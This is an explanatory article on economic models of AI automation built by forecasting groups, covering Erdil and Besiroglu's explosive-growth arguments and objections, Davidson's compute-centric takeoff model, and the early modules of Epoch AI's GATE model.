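# Economic models of AI automation built by AI forecasting groups since 2023

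## Why automating labour could speed up growth, and who models it

Economic models of AI automation describe what happens to output, investment and technical progress when machines take over work that people now do. Academic economists have built such models for decades. Since 2023, they have also come from forecasting groups, which are organisations outside AI companies and universities that mainly measure, model or forecast AI progress and its effects. The best known are Epoch AI, Forethought, METR and the AI Futures Project. Their models combine growth theory from economics with data on chips, algorithms and AI performance, and each result holds only under its model's assumptions.

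Output per person in the richest economies has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1900, which doubles it roughly every 35 years. Much of the modelling is about whether AI could push the growth of world output above 30 per cent a year, a pace that doubles output in under three years. Tom Davidson used that threshold for "explosive growth" in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), and later work mostly kept it. Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) made it stricter by requiring world output in a year to exceed 130 per cent of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound after a disaster does not count. The threshold is a convention, about ten times the normal growth of a rich economy. Theorists often use "explosive growth" to mean growth whose rate keeps rising, so an economy that grew at a constant 35 per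 cent would meet the first definition but not this one.

### Production functions, tasks and ideas

A production function is a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The most common one, the Cobb–Douglas function, has two inputs, labour L and capital K (machines, buildings, computers):

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6

The exponents measure how strongly output Y responds to each input. Here 1 per cent more labour yields about 0.6 per cent more output. In a competitive economy the exponent on labour also equals the share of national income that goes to workers, so economists can estimate it from the national accounts, usually at between 0.6 and 0.7. The two exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output, which economists call constant returns to scale.

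The remaining term, A, is total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Nobody observes it directly. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 per cent, labour by 1 per cent and capital by 3 per cent. Labour accounts for 0.6 points of output growth and capital for 1.2, and statisticians count the remaining 1.2 points as TFP growth. That figure includes the effects of better techniques and better management, as well as measurement errors.

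This formula does not represent machines that do part of what workers do, but a task model does. It describes the economy as a set of tasks, each done by people or by machines, whose outputs combine into total output. Automation means that a task passes from people to machines. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, two Stanford economists, illustrate this with farming in *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), listing hoes, then horses with ploughs, then tractors, then tractors that steer by GPS. In the accompanying paper, they estimate that, within a given task, the productivity of capital in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour, so productivity in a task grows faster once machines take it over.

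How much the economy gains depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. When it is above 1, plenty of one input makes up for a shortage of another. When it is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. For example, a hospital that reads scans instantly still cannot treat more patients than its nurses can look after. Modellers often express the elasticity through a parameter, rho, with the elasticity equal to 1/(1 − rho). A rho of 0 gives an elasticity of 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, and a rho of −1 gives an elasticity of one half.

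Growth theory also has to explain where TFP comes from. In Paul Romer's 1990 model it comes from paid research, and the model relied on the fact that any number of firms can use the same idea at once, whereas only one can use a given lathe. In the first models of this kind, a larger economy had more researchers and therefore permanently faster growth. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) recounts that this does not fit the historical record. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed a fix called semi-endogenous growth, in which research still drives productivity but new ideas get harder to find. A fixed number of researchers then makes slower and slower progress, so steady growth needs ever more research effort, which in the long run has meant more people.

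### Labour that money can buy

On this theory, population limits modern growth. A society today can invest part of its output in more machines, and in more research if it can find people to do it, but it cannot get more people this way. In Davidson's account (on the website of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy), more output once supported more people, who produced more output and more ideas, so growth accelerated over the centuries. In the late nineteenth century, birth rates fell in countries growing rich (the demographic transition), and more output no longer led to more workers. Capital and technology alone did not have increasing returns, so the leading economies settled into steady growth.

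AI that can do people's work would restore the link. Digital workers are running copies of an AI system, counted by the number of people who would do the same amount of a task. A firm gets more of them by buying chips and electricity, so an economy can accumulate labour by spending. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, an essay on Epoch AI's later GATE model, Potlogea and Ho (2025) write that the one lesson to draw from the whole literature is that AI labour is "much more accumulable than human labor".

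In the formula above, if digital workers doubled the effective labour force within a year while capital and TFP stayed fixed, output would rise by a factor of 2 to the power 0.6, or about 52 per cent. To reach the 30 per cent threshold, effective labour would have to grow by about 55 per cent a year. Human labour forces grow by something like 1 per cent a year, which adds 0.6 percentage points to growth. The 52 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumed doubling, which would require as many digital workers as there are people now employed, able to do the full range of work those people do.

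Adding workers brings diminishing returns if capital stays fixed, because each new batch of workers has fewer machines to work with. If capital doubles along with labour, output doubles too, and an economy that keeps reinvesting can sustain a constant, possibly very high, growth rate. Research can push growth higher still by raising TFP. In an influential 2020 paper, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated how fast ideas get harder to find in the United States, and their figures imply that doubling research effort eventually raises TFP by a factor of about 2 to the power 0.32, or 1.25. Doubling labour, capital and research together therefore eventually makes output about 2.5 times as large. The economy then has more than twice as much to reinvest in inputs that have only doubled, so the next doubling comes sooner and the growth rate rises.

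Academic economists have separately reached similar results. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of the theory, finds that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically even without automated research. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. The argument therefore depends most on machines being able to do nearly all of the work in making things.

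### Three arguments for explosive growth

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu wrote their 2023 review while working at Epoch AI. They examined what standard growth models each imply once AI can substitute for human labour, without running a simulation. They then went through nine objections, giving each a rough probability of being what prevents explosive growth.

Their main argument is the one from ideas. They write output as TFP multiplied by accumulable inputs raised to a power d, which measures the returns to scale on everything that investment can increase. If labour is among those inputs, d should be close to 1, because twice the workers in twice the factories should produce about twice as much. Growth then accelerates if d plus the returns to research exceeds 1. Bloom's figure for the returns to research is 0.32, so d must exceed 0.68. Below that value the feedback fades out, and exactly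 at it growth is steady. Above it, the claim is that growth would speed up until some input left out of the model ran short. The equations in that case send output to infinity at a finite date, but no one takes that literally.

Erdil and Besiroglu think this argument is strong because semi-endogenous theory fits history fairly well. The theory accounts for the long acceleration in growth before 1900, the slowdown as population growth fell, and the fact that no leading economy has sustained growth much above the fastest rates of population growth. They call the evidence "moderately strong" and grant that other explanations of history, such as those that treat institutions as the main cause, would weaken the argument.

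The second argument leaves out ideas. TFP is constant, returns to scale are constant, and only the number of digital workers and the stock of ordinary capital grow. The growth rate depends on how much the economy saves and what a digital worker costs. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that cost from two figures. Joseph Carlsmith's best guess, in a 2020 report, was that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, and AI hardware at 2023 prices delivered about 2 × 10^18 operations a year per dollar. A digital worker as efficient as a brain would therefore cost about $15,000. With a labour exponent of 0.7, the growth rate is about one and a half times the saving rate, so an economy that saves a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done, just reaches 30 per cent a year.

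This result leaves little margin. Carlsmith's higher estimate of 10^16 operations raises the cost tenfold, and the economy would then have to save its entire output, so Erdil and Besiroglu say that explosive growth looks unlikely in that case at 2023 prices. If chips and machines wear out at 30 per cent a year, the required saving rate doubles to 40 per cent, a rate seen in East Asia. They also model delays between saving and usable capital and find that a lag of a few years cuts growth to about 60 per cent of its original rate, which they regard as small compared with their other uncertainties. For an economy at the threshold, though, growth would fall from 30 per cent to about 19. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies and any rise in chip prices as demand grows.

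On the other side, they note that hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years when they wrote, and that software may come to use computation better than brains do. The argument is fragile at 2023 prices, but both factors would strengthen it greatly if the AI in question arrives a decade or two later.

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves also raise a conceptual worry. A larger population of workers, digital or not, makes more of everything without necessarily making any one person's life richer in new ways. If humans remain the only consumers, each would have to consume enormously more. They answer that even within rich countries, the gap between the average person and the wealthiest is so large that closing it would multiply output many times over without new technology, if resources allow.

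Their third argument doesn't require full automation, and it relies on a level effect (a one-off rise in output) rather than a growth effect (a lasting change in the growth rate). If AI took over most tasks quickly, the one-off rise could be large enough to push growth above 30 per cent a year while it lasted. In their example, people keep a tenth of all tasks, the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, and output still rises a hundredfold. At 30 per cent a year, that rise would take about eighteen years, so growth would count as explosive if automation finished sooner.

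Erdil and Besiroglu are least confident in this argument. The hundredfold figure assumes an unlimited supply of machine effort on every automated task, but they estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million digital workers. They also lack a good basis for estimating how many tasks people would still do. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the same kind of model to reach a more cautious conclusion, that large gains will be delayed because growth speeds up only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the tasks that hold the others back.

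### Nine objections and a verdict

In the table, "unlikely" means a 10 to 33 per cent probability that the objection prevents explosive growth if AI can do most work, and "very unlikely" means a 1 to 10 per cent probability.

| Objection | Rating by Erdil and Besiroglu | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | Unlikely | The economic and military rewards are too large, and training gets cheaper |
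| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Energy use could grow about 1,000-fold and built-up land about 100-fold |
| Automation proceeds slowly | Unlikely | Crossing even the widest plausible gap in computing power takes 40 years at most |
| AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised | Unlikely | It would have to leave something like a quarter of tasks with people |
| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Revisions to official figures show no steady bias |
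| Research proves harder than expected | Very unlikely | Sheer numbers of digital workers could still raise output |
| People prefer services from other people | Very unlikely | Such tasks are too few |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | None of them made labour accumulable |
| Physical limits bind | Very unlikely | They lie many powers of ten away |

Erdil and Besiroglu's reply on regulation rests largely on an analogy with nuclear technology. They concede that governments can police large training runs because these leave a physical footprint, which makes control more plausible than it looked a decade earlier. But they expect AI rules to resemble the control of nuclear weapons, which was patchy and did not stop proliferation, more than the regulation of nuclear power, which governments had weaker reasons to resist. They also cite Britain, which from the 1780s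 to the 1840s forbade skilled workers to emigrate and manufacturers to export machinery. Smugglers carried men, machines and blueprints abroad until the government gave up. Because Britain was trying to keep an advantage from its rivals, this case is weaker evidence about whether countries would restrict a technology at home out of fear.

The paper treats scarce inputs as the most serious objection to explosive growth. Growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the beginnings of agriculture, and one new bottleneck, population, appeared in that time. From this single case the paper derives a 40 per cent chance that another bottleneck will stop growth before it speeds up tenfold, then lowers the figure because the specific candidates look weak. There is enough land for the economy to expand a hundredfold, but at 30 per cent growth a year it would run out in about eighteen years if land use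 never became more efficient, so this reply supports only a short period of explosive growth. For capital, the nearest precedent is China, whose economy grew about 10 per cent a year for long stretches and about 15 per cent in its best years, half the 30 per cent threshold for explosive growth.

They consider slow automation one of the more compelling objections. Some tasks, most likely those involving robotics, may need vastly more computing power than others, and even a very large rise in output is not explosive growth if it takes long enough. A ten-thousandfold rise over 80 years, for example, is growth of only 12 per cent a year. They reply that published estimates put the gap between AI with noticeable economic effects and AI that can do everything at no more than ten orders of magnitude of computing power, which hardware and software progress would cover in 30 to 40 years. But the same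 rise spread evenly over 35 years is still only growth of almost exactly 30 per cent a year, the threshold for explosive growth. Their other reply is stronger. When tasks depend on one another, automating the last ones produces the largest gains, so growth would be concentrated near the end of the process even if automation proceeded at a steady pace.

None of the nine objections looks decisive on its own, but together they could be. If they are independent and each has the middle probability of its band, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is only about one in four. Erdil and Besiroglu reject this calculation because the objections are not independent. Most would weaken together if large numbers of capable AI systems turned out to be good at getting around obstacles in general, and several would strengthen together if the elasticity of substitution between tasks were very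 low.

They conclude that if AI becomes able to do most or all tasks this century, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not" (33 to 66 per cent on their scale), and that a figure below 20 per cent is unreasonably low. Their introduction states the odds without this condition, but they argue only for the conditional claim. Epoch AI's summary on its website, *Explosive Growth from AI*, puts the odds at "slightly better than even". Davidson was more cautious two years earlier. In the blog post introducing his report for Open Philanthropy, he gave explosive growth this century a probability of at least 10 per cent, or more than a third if human-level AI arrives.

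The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the result follows trivially from a knife-edge condition. Once machines replace labour, output depends only on inputs that investment can increase. If returns to those inputs are even slightly below constant, growth eventually dies down, and if they are slightly above, output goes to infinity. This criticism applies directly to the second argument, which assumes exactly constant returns. The first is less vulnerable because returns can drop to 0.68 before the acceleration stops. But that margin comes entirely from Bloom's estimate, which measures how human researchers fared in the American economy and may not apply to an economy whose researchers are mostly software.

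Both authors have since left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *AGI is still 30 years away*, they still expected explosive growth, but only after about 2045.

### The groups behind the models

Seven people led by Jaime Sevilla founded Epoch AI in 2022 to collect data on machine learning trends and use it to make quantitative forecasts. Epoch AI published Erdil and Besiroglu's review and later the GATE model.

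Forethought is a small non-profit that studies how societies could prepare for very capable AI. Davidson moved there from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which he wrote his 2023 model of AI takeoff. Forethought's best-known models concern AI that improves its own software. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that these models assume AI research is already fully automated.

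METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, tests what AI systems can do on their own and measures the length of the tasks they can complete. Its economists use such measurements to study how much AI speeds up AI research.

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, is known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress. Its simulation models the automation of research inside an AI company, not the wider economy.

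## Tom Davidson's takeoff model, 2023

Davidson's 2021 report on explosive growth, the forerunner of his model, assumed AI that can do most work and examined how it would affect the economy. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to reach that level of AI once AI had begun to matter. His Full Takeoff Model was the first to simulate chips, research, automation and output together, and the researchers who built Epoch AI's GATE model credit it as an inspiration. Epoch AI wrote the code and ran the simulations. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, also from Epoch AI, introduces a website where anyone can change the inputs.

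Davidson defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. A task is cognitive if someone could do it remotely or if the brain does it, so diagnosing a leak counts as a cognitive part of a plumber's job but turning the wrench does not. "Readily" means that firms could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone now doing it.

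Davidson concedes that the 20 per cent starting point is fairly arbitrary. It corresponds to AI that could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. He reasons that a few one-off successes such as driverless cars could reach 5 per cent, and that by 50 per cent AI might already have transformed the economy.

### How the loop works

Davidson measures AI progress by the effective compute in the largest training run, which is the product of three things:

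effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

The unit is the number of operations (FLOP) it would have taken to get the same result with 2020 algorithms. Because the three terms multiply, their growth rates add.

The loop starts with spending. Davidson expected companies and governments to "wake up" to what AI could earn once it can automate 6 per cent of tasks. From then on, world spending on AI chips doubles about every three years, a rate he averaged from the growth of the chipmaker TSMC, munitions output in the Second World War and the time it takes to build a chip factory. The share of the world's chips devoted to the largest training run also rises, up to a ceiling of about a tenth. Davidson writes that this share triples each year, but he also gives a continuous growth rate of 72 per cent, which would only about double it.

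Research then increases the effective compute each dollar buys. Davidson estimated from historical data that operations per dollar double about five times for every doubling of cumulative hardware research, and that software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for every doubling of cumulative software research. Forecasters now call the software figure r, and much of his later work at Forethought is about it. After the wake-up, hardware research inputs grow by 17 per cent a year instead of about 4, and software research labour by 25 per cent instead of 20. Hardware responds slowly because decades of past research dominate the cumulative total. Even after annual spending switches from 5 to 17 per cent growth, the total's growth rate takes about eight years to exceed 10 per cent a year.

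Effective compute in turn determines the share of tasks that AI can do. In Davidson's central case, a training run of 10^32 operations produces AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, and one of 10^36 produces AI that can do them all. He sets the thresholds for research tasks slightly lower, so AI starts to speed up its own development before it has much effect on the rest of the economy.

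Davidson adapted the task models of growth economics to estimate how automating tasks raises output. If AI takes over a share x of tasks, workers move to the remaining 1 − x, and each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − x) times as many workers. Output rises by at least that factor, provided that AI matches what people used to do on the automated tasks. If AI does far more than they did, output rises further, but the tasks still done by people limit the gain. Davidson's central value for rho is −0.5, which means an elasticity of substitution between tasks of two thirds. At that value, even unlimited AI on the automated tasks can multiply output by no more than 1/(1 − x)^3. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by between 2 and 8, and automating a fifth multiplies it by between 1.25 and about 2.

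*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three production functions of this kind, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. All three combine labour and effective compute with capital. Capital also limits output, because neither people nor AI can do the tasks that machines and buildings do. Davidson's "wild guess" is that, with capital fixed, unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would multiply output of goods and services about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the scarce input is chips for running experiments.

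Higher output raises spending on training, which Davidson sets as a share of GDP, and faster research lets that spending buy more effective compute. The larger training run automates more tasks, and the loop repeats. The model multiplies human and AI contributions to research, so if firms double the people and equipment they put into hardware research while AI doubles the effective input, total research input quadruples.

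### The compute requirement and the FLOP gap

Four inputs have stated ranges wide enough to change the forecast a great deal.

| Input | Davidson's central value | Range he considers |
|---|---|---|
| Compute requirement (all cognitive tasks) | 10^36 operations | 10^33 to 10^39 in his comparison scenarios |
| FLOP gap (from 20 to 100 per cent of tasks) | 4 powers of ten | 1 to 8 powers of ten |
| World spending on AI chips, after the wake-up | 22 per cent growth a year | 10 to 40 per cent |
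| Share of chips in the largest run, after the wake-up | Two- to threefold a year, up to a ceiling | From tenfold in four years to a hundredfold in one |

Davidson based the compute requirement on Ajeya Cotra's Bio Anchors report, an earlier Open Philanthropy forecast. Cotra used analogies with biological systems and trends in machine learning to estimate how much computation would have been enough to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms. Her median was 10^35 operations. Davidson raised this to 10^36 because AI that can do every cognitive task should be harder to build than AI that transforms the economy. The largest training run he knew of in July 2022 had used about 3 × 10^24 operations, so his central case required roughly 300 billion times as much effective compute.

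Davidson had no such starting point for the FLOP gap, so he estimated it in his full *Takeoff speeds report* from several kinds of weak evidence. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much effective compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing a fifth of language tasks to doing all of them, which suggests a gap of about five powers of ten. Extrapolating from test scores gave a similar figure after he widened the estimate to reflect the greater variety of work in the economy.

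Davidson inferred a smaller gap from studies of brain size, which suggested that a brain 10 per cent larger might add about 4.5 IQ points. If that held over a tenfold increase in size, it would add about 110 points, which he reckoned was enough to go from doing under a fifth of tasks to doing nearly all of them. Training compute rises with roughly the square of a model's size, so the gap would be two powers of ten. He also expected firms to find it hard to automate only part of a job, in which case AI would have little economic effect until it could do nearly everything. His weighted average of all the evidence was about four powers of ten, which he lowered to two or three for a compute requirement of 10^30 and raised to five or six for one of 10^38 or more.

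For a given full-automation requirement, a larger gap makes takeoff start earlier and last longer. Suppose effective compute starts at 10^30 operations and grows by half a power of ten a year, a little over threefold, and full automation requires 10^36. Full automation then arrives after 12 years. If the gap is four powers of ten, AI can perform 20 per cent of tasks at 10^32, four years in, and takeoff lasts eight years. With a gap of two, takeoff starts at 10^34 and lasts four years, and with a gap of six it starts immediately and lasts all 12.

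In this example, the size of the gap changes when takeoff starts but not when it ends. In the full model, growth is not fixed, and a wider gap brings full automation sooner because AI starts helping with research at a lower level of compute. For any given compute requirement, an earlier date for full automation therefore goes with a slower takeoff. Small gaps also close faster than the fixed rate implies. Raising the largest training run's share of the world's chips might cover one power of ten by itself, and Davidson estimates that a gap of two powers of ten would then take only two to three years to close.

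### The forecast

With Davidson's central values and no automation of research, a rough calculation gives a takeoff of about eight years. The full simulation includes delays that the calculation leaves out, which lengthen the takeoff to about 12 years. Letting AI automate research and production shortens it to about five.

Davidson and Epoch AI then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing the inputs at random between conservative and aggressive values. They redrew any combination which implied that AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy or 5 per cent of AI research. This filter rules out many cases that pair an easy end point with a wide gap, which lowers the median gap to 3.3 powers of ten. The table gives the resulting takeoff lengths, all conditional on full automation by 2100, beside Davidson's own probabilities, which allow for what the model leaves out.

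| Probability of a shorter takeoff | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
| 20 per cent | 1.2 years | 0.8 years |
| 50 per cent | 2.9 years | 3 years |
| 80 per cent | 7.6 years | 10 years |
| 90 per cent | 12.5 years | 20 years |

Davidson's own forecast is wider than the simulation's in both directions. He added about 10 percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mostly because progress might jump. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30 per cent, because deploying AI, gathering data and moving workers to new jobs all take time, while the model assumes they happen instantly.

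The simulation's median date for full automation of cognitive work was 2043, ten years earlier than the Bio Anchors median with the same distribution for the compute requirement. In the median results, world output is doubling every 8.4 years five years before full automation, and every 2.4 years two years before it. Davidson thought these growth rates were too high because the model has no deployment delays. He expected AI to go from matching professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year.

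*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, because the slope is continuous but the descent is still fast and terrifying. The comparison is fair, since the simulation contains no jumps but still gives a one in ten chance of a takeoff shorter than ten months.

### Criticisms and replies

Trent Kannegieter, who presented his review to Davidson and posted it at Davidson's encouragement, offered five arguments for later dates than Davidson forecast. But the reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought there was a good chance of a much earlier and faster takeoff.

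That reviewer distrusted the compute requirement because it rests on comparing brains with artificial networks. Networks have less noise and run faster, so the reviewer would not have been surprised to see them match the brain with 1 per cent of its synapses. A new technique could also get around the requirement. The reviewer's example was chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Davidson's measure of software efficiency does not capture this technique. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) calls Cotra's report prescient about the AI boom and the gains from scale, but the report could be right about both and still wrong about the amount of compute.

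Davidson responds by treating the training requirement as very uncertain and testing other values. With a median requirement of about 10^31, the median date moves from 2043 to 2033, while the median takeoff shortens only from 2.9 years to 1.7. The dispute over brains therefore affects the date more than the length of takeoff. He also grants that AI might need a smaller training run if it can think for longer. He calculates that by the time a company could train fully capable AI, there would be enough chips to run about 10 trillion copies, and that using those chips for longer thinking could cut the training requirement by a factor of 10 to 1,000. He left this option off in the central case. The reviewer wanted it on because the results are so sensitive to it, and that seems the better default.

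The reviewer's objection to the FLOP gap runs in the opposite direction, since it suggests that Davidson's estimate is too low. The difference in compute between a weak Go player and a champion is weak evidence about the distance between the easiest and hardest jobs in the economy. The brain comparisons give at most a lower bound, and an average of lower bounds will tend to be too low. Davidson himself says these comparisons understate the gap, because AI is much better at some tasks than others, but he still includes them in his average. The main consideration on the other side is his argument about partly automated jobs, which depends on how quickly firms reorganise.

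Another weakness is that investment in the model follows Davidson's rule whatever the returns. If companies learned that the last tasks needed a thousand times more compute than they had thought, they would presumably cut back, but the rule doesn't allow for that. Davidson lists this among his limitations and calls the rule a set of "hacky assumptions". He argues that, after the wake-up, the speed at which the world can design and build chips will limit total computing power more than willingness to pay will. That may be right for the world's stock of chips, but the argument is weaker for the timing of the wake-up and the share of chips that goes into a single run, both of which depend on what investors expect to earn. In GATE, a social planner chooses investment instead.

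### What later evidence has overtaken

Davidson's growth rates have held up less well than the rest of his model. He assumed that algorithms for training fully capable AI would double in efficiency every two and a half years, and called this conservative because most measurements in narrower fields gave one to two years. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, put recent software progress at about two and a half times a year, a doubling every nine months. They estimate that effective compute in the largest training runs, which also reflects higher spending and cheaper chips, grew about tenfold a year over the preceding decade. Epoch AI's later figures give about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the model as first published.

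Going from 3 × 10^24 operations in 2022 to 10^36 would take about 29 years at the slower pace and about 11 at the faster one, without any help from automated research. The faster pace can't simply continue, because about half of it came from spending that tripled every year. At that rate, a training run that cost $10 million in 2022 would cost about $1.8 trillion 11 years later.

The filter on the simulations is also out of date because it allowed AI to automate no more than 5 per cent of AI research. One rerun of the model used the twelvefold growth rate and assumed that AI could already do 1 to 10 per cent of AI research tasks. It lowered the compute requirement to about 10^32 and moved full automation to around 2030.

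The forecast of takeoff length is less sensitive to these changes. In his slides, Davidson still estimates about three years, using a gap of 3.5 powers of ten and growth of 1.3 powers of ten a year. He assumes that growth in spending slows during takeoff while AI speeds up research. The size of the gap remains a guess, because nobody can directly measure the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate.

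## How Epoch AI's GATE model works

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, or GATE. It has the same feedback loop as Davidson's model, but Davidson wrote a rule for how spending on AI would grow, whereas GATE uses a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who allocates the world's resources to make households as well off as possible. Investment therefore depends on the returns the planner expects.

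In *GATE*, Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) call their model an integrated assessment model, a term from climate economics for models that join a physical process to an economy. It has three modules. The first turns money into effective compute, the second turns effective compute into automated tasks and digital workers, and the third turns the resulting work into output and divides that output between consumption and investment. Anyone can change the inputs on a public website. Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts rather than predictions, and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers.

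### From money to effective compute

The planner can spend money on chips, on research into better chips, or on research into better algorithms. Hardware efficiency, H, is the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. It starts at 10^18 in 2025, based on Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 10^15 operations a second and cost around $40,000. Software efficiency, S, starts at 1. An S of 2 means each operation achieves as much as two did with the algorithms of early 2025.

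Both follow the same law of motion, a formula for how a quantity changes over time. For software it is:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × (yearly research spending)^λ

λ measures how strongly progress responds to spending, and φ measures how much harder improvements become as efficiency rises. The constant θ makes the growth rate match the paper's estimates for early 2025 of 70 per cent a year for software and 27.5 per cent a year for hardware. This is semi-endogenous growth theory applied to chips and algorithms.

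With the default values, software progress is expensive to sustain. Doubling the research budget raises the growth rate only from 70 per cent a year to about 77, because λ is 0.14. Doubling software efficiency lowers the rate from 70 per cent to about 56, because φ is 0.32. To keep software growing at 70 per cent a year, the planner would have to raise the budget almost fivefold every time efficiency doubled. Hardware has a φ of only 0.077, so keeping its growth steady would take a budget increase of just under half for each doubling of hardware efficiency.

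This low λ of 0.14 is the product of two estimates. The first is 0.4, because progress on the chess program Stockfish rose with research labour to the power 0.4. The second is 0.35, because extra money buys less than proportionally more labour. Dividing 0.4 by φ gives returns to research labour of 1.25 for software and 5.2 for hardware, but the returns to research spending are only 0.44 and 1.8. Epoch AI's documentation lists 1.25 and 5.2 beside a λ of 0.14, as though they were returns to spending. On that reading, the same growth in spending yields nearly three times as much long-run progress.

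Chips and algorithms cannot improve for ever, so the authors multiply each growth rate by a factor that falls from 1 at the start to 0 at a ceiling:

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

S_0 is the starting value and S_max is the ceiling, 10,000 by default for software. Once software is 100 times as efficient as in 2025, its efficiency is halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale and grows at half the rate it would without a ceiling. The hardware ceiling is 10^23 operations a year per dollar, 100,000 times the starting value. It assumes the best energy efficiency that today's type of chip could reach, electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour and a ten-year chip life.

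GATE's estimate of how much software can still improve rests on less evidence. A theoretical argument about image recognition suggested room for about ten more powers of ten, a comparison with the human brain suggested twelve, and an extrapolation of past progress suggested four. GATE uses four, the most cautious estimate.

Spending on chips adds to the world's stock of computing hardware, Q, which also wears out:

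change in Q per year = (effective investment × H) − 0.3 × Q

The 30 per cent rate comes from the 18,688 graphics chips in Titan, an American supercomputer, which lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. That lifetime implies a rate closer to 36 per cent, though chips installed later lasted longer.

Effective investment is what the budget would buy at normal prices, after subtracting adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. If the planner adds a share x to the stock in one year, each chip costs its normal price multiplied by

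((1 + 2x)^4 − 1) / 8x

At the default values, buying the equivalent of 10 per cent of the existing stock in a year costs about 1.3 times the normal price, buying 50 per cent costs 3.75 times, and buying 100 per cent costs ten times. These purchases include replacements, so just keeping the stock constant costs about 2.3 times the normal price. The 2 in the formula is an adjustment time in years, close to the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a chip factory. The exponent of 4 reflects a judgement that the chip supply chain is harder to expand than other industries.

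Heat sets a final limit on hardware in GATE. Usable compute is Q / (1 + Q/Q_max), where Q is the compute that chips could perform without this limit. Q_max is 2 × 10^38 operations a year, roughly what the best possible chips could do with 1 per cent of the solar energy reaching Earth, or about 100 times the energy people use today. The world's AI chips could perform about 10^29 operations a year when GATE's defaults were set, so the limit has little effect until the stock of chips has grown about a hundred-millionfold.

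Effective compute, C, is usable compute multiplied by software efficiency. Far from the heat limit, it changes like this:

change in C per year = (growth rate of S × C) − 0.3 × C + (effective investment × H × S)

In GATE, growth in software efficiency (S) multiplies the whole existing stock of effective compute, but hardware efficiency (H) applies only to new investment. Suppose the world's chips provide 100 units of effective compute. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips provide 200, because companies can copy a better algorithm to every data centre at almost no cost. If hardware efficiency doubles instead, the old chips still provide 100, and only chips bought from then on provide more compute per dollar. Hardware research therefore raises effective compute only as fast as the planner replaces and expands the stock.

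### From effective compute to automated tasks

Each year the planner divides effective compute between training and inference. GATE has a single training run that never ends, and the planner adds compute to it every year. The GATE paper defends this simplification on the grounds that training budgets grow so fast that the latest additions make up most of the total, and that companies now refine their models more or less continuously.

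Inference can make up for some training, because an AI system that runs for longer can compare more possible answers, just as a chess engine plays better when it searches more moves. In GATE:

capability = training compute × (runtime multiplier)^(1/2)

Running a system 100 times longer therefore has the same effect as a training run ten times larger. Running time can increase by a factor of at most 100,000, which raises capability by a factor of about 300. Both numbers are based on a 2023 study by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson. Past that limit, only a larger training run makes harder tasks possible.

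Capability determines the share of tasks that AI can do. The share stays at its starting value until capability reaches a threshold, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute:

share = s + (1 − s) × (log C_cap − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

The starting share is s, capability is C_cap, and C_full is the compute requirement at which AI can do everything. The threshold, C_start, is lower than C_full by the FLOP gap, which comes from Davidson.

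For example, with a starting share of 0.1, a requirement of 10^36 operations and a FLOP gap of 6, the threshold is 10^30. A capability of 10^33 is halfway between the threshold and the requirement in powers of ten, so the share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Each further tenfold increase adds 0.15, which brings the share to 0.7 at 10^34 and 1 at 10^36.

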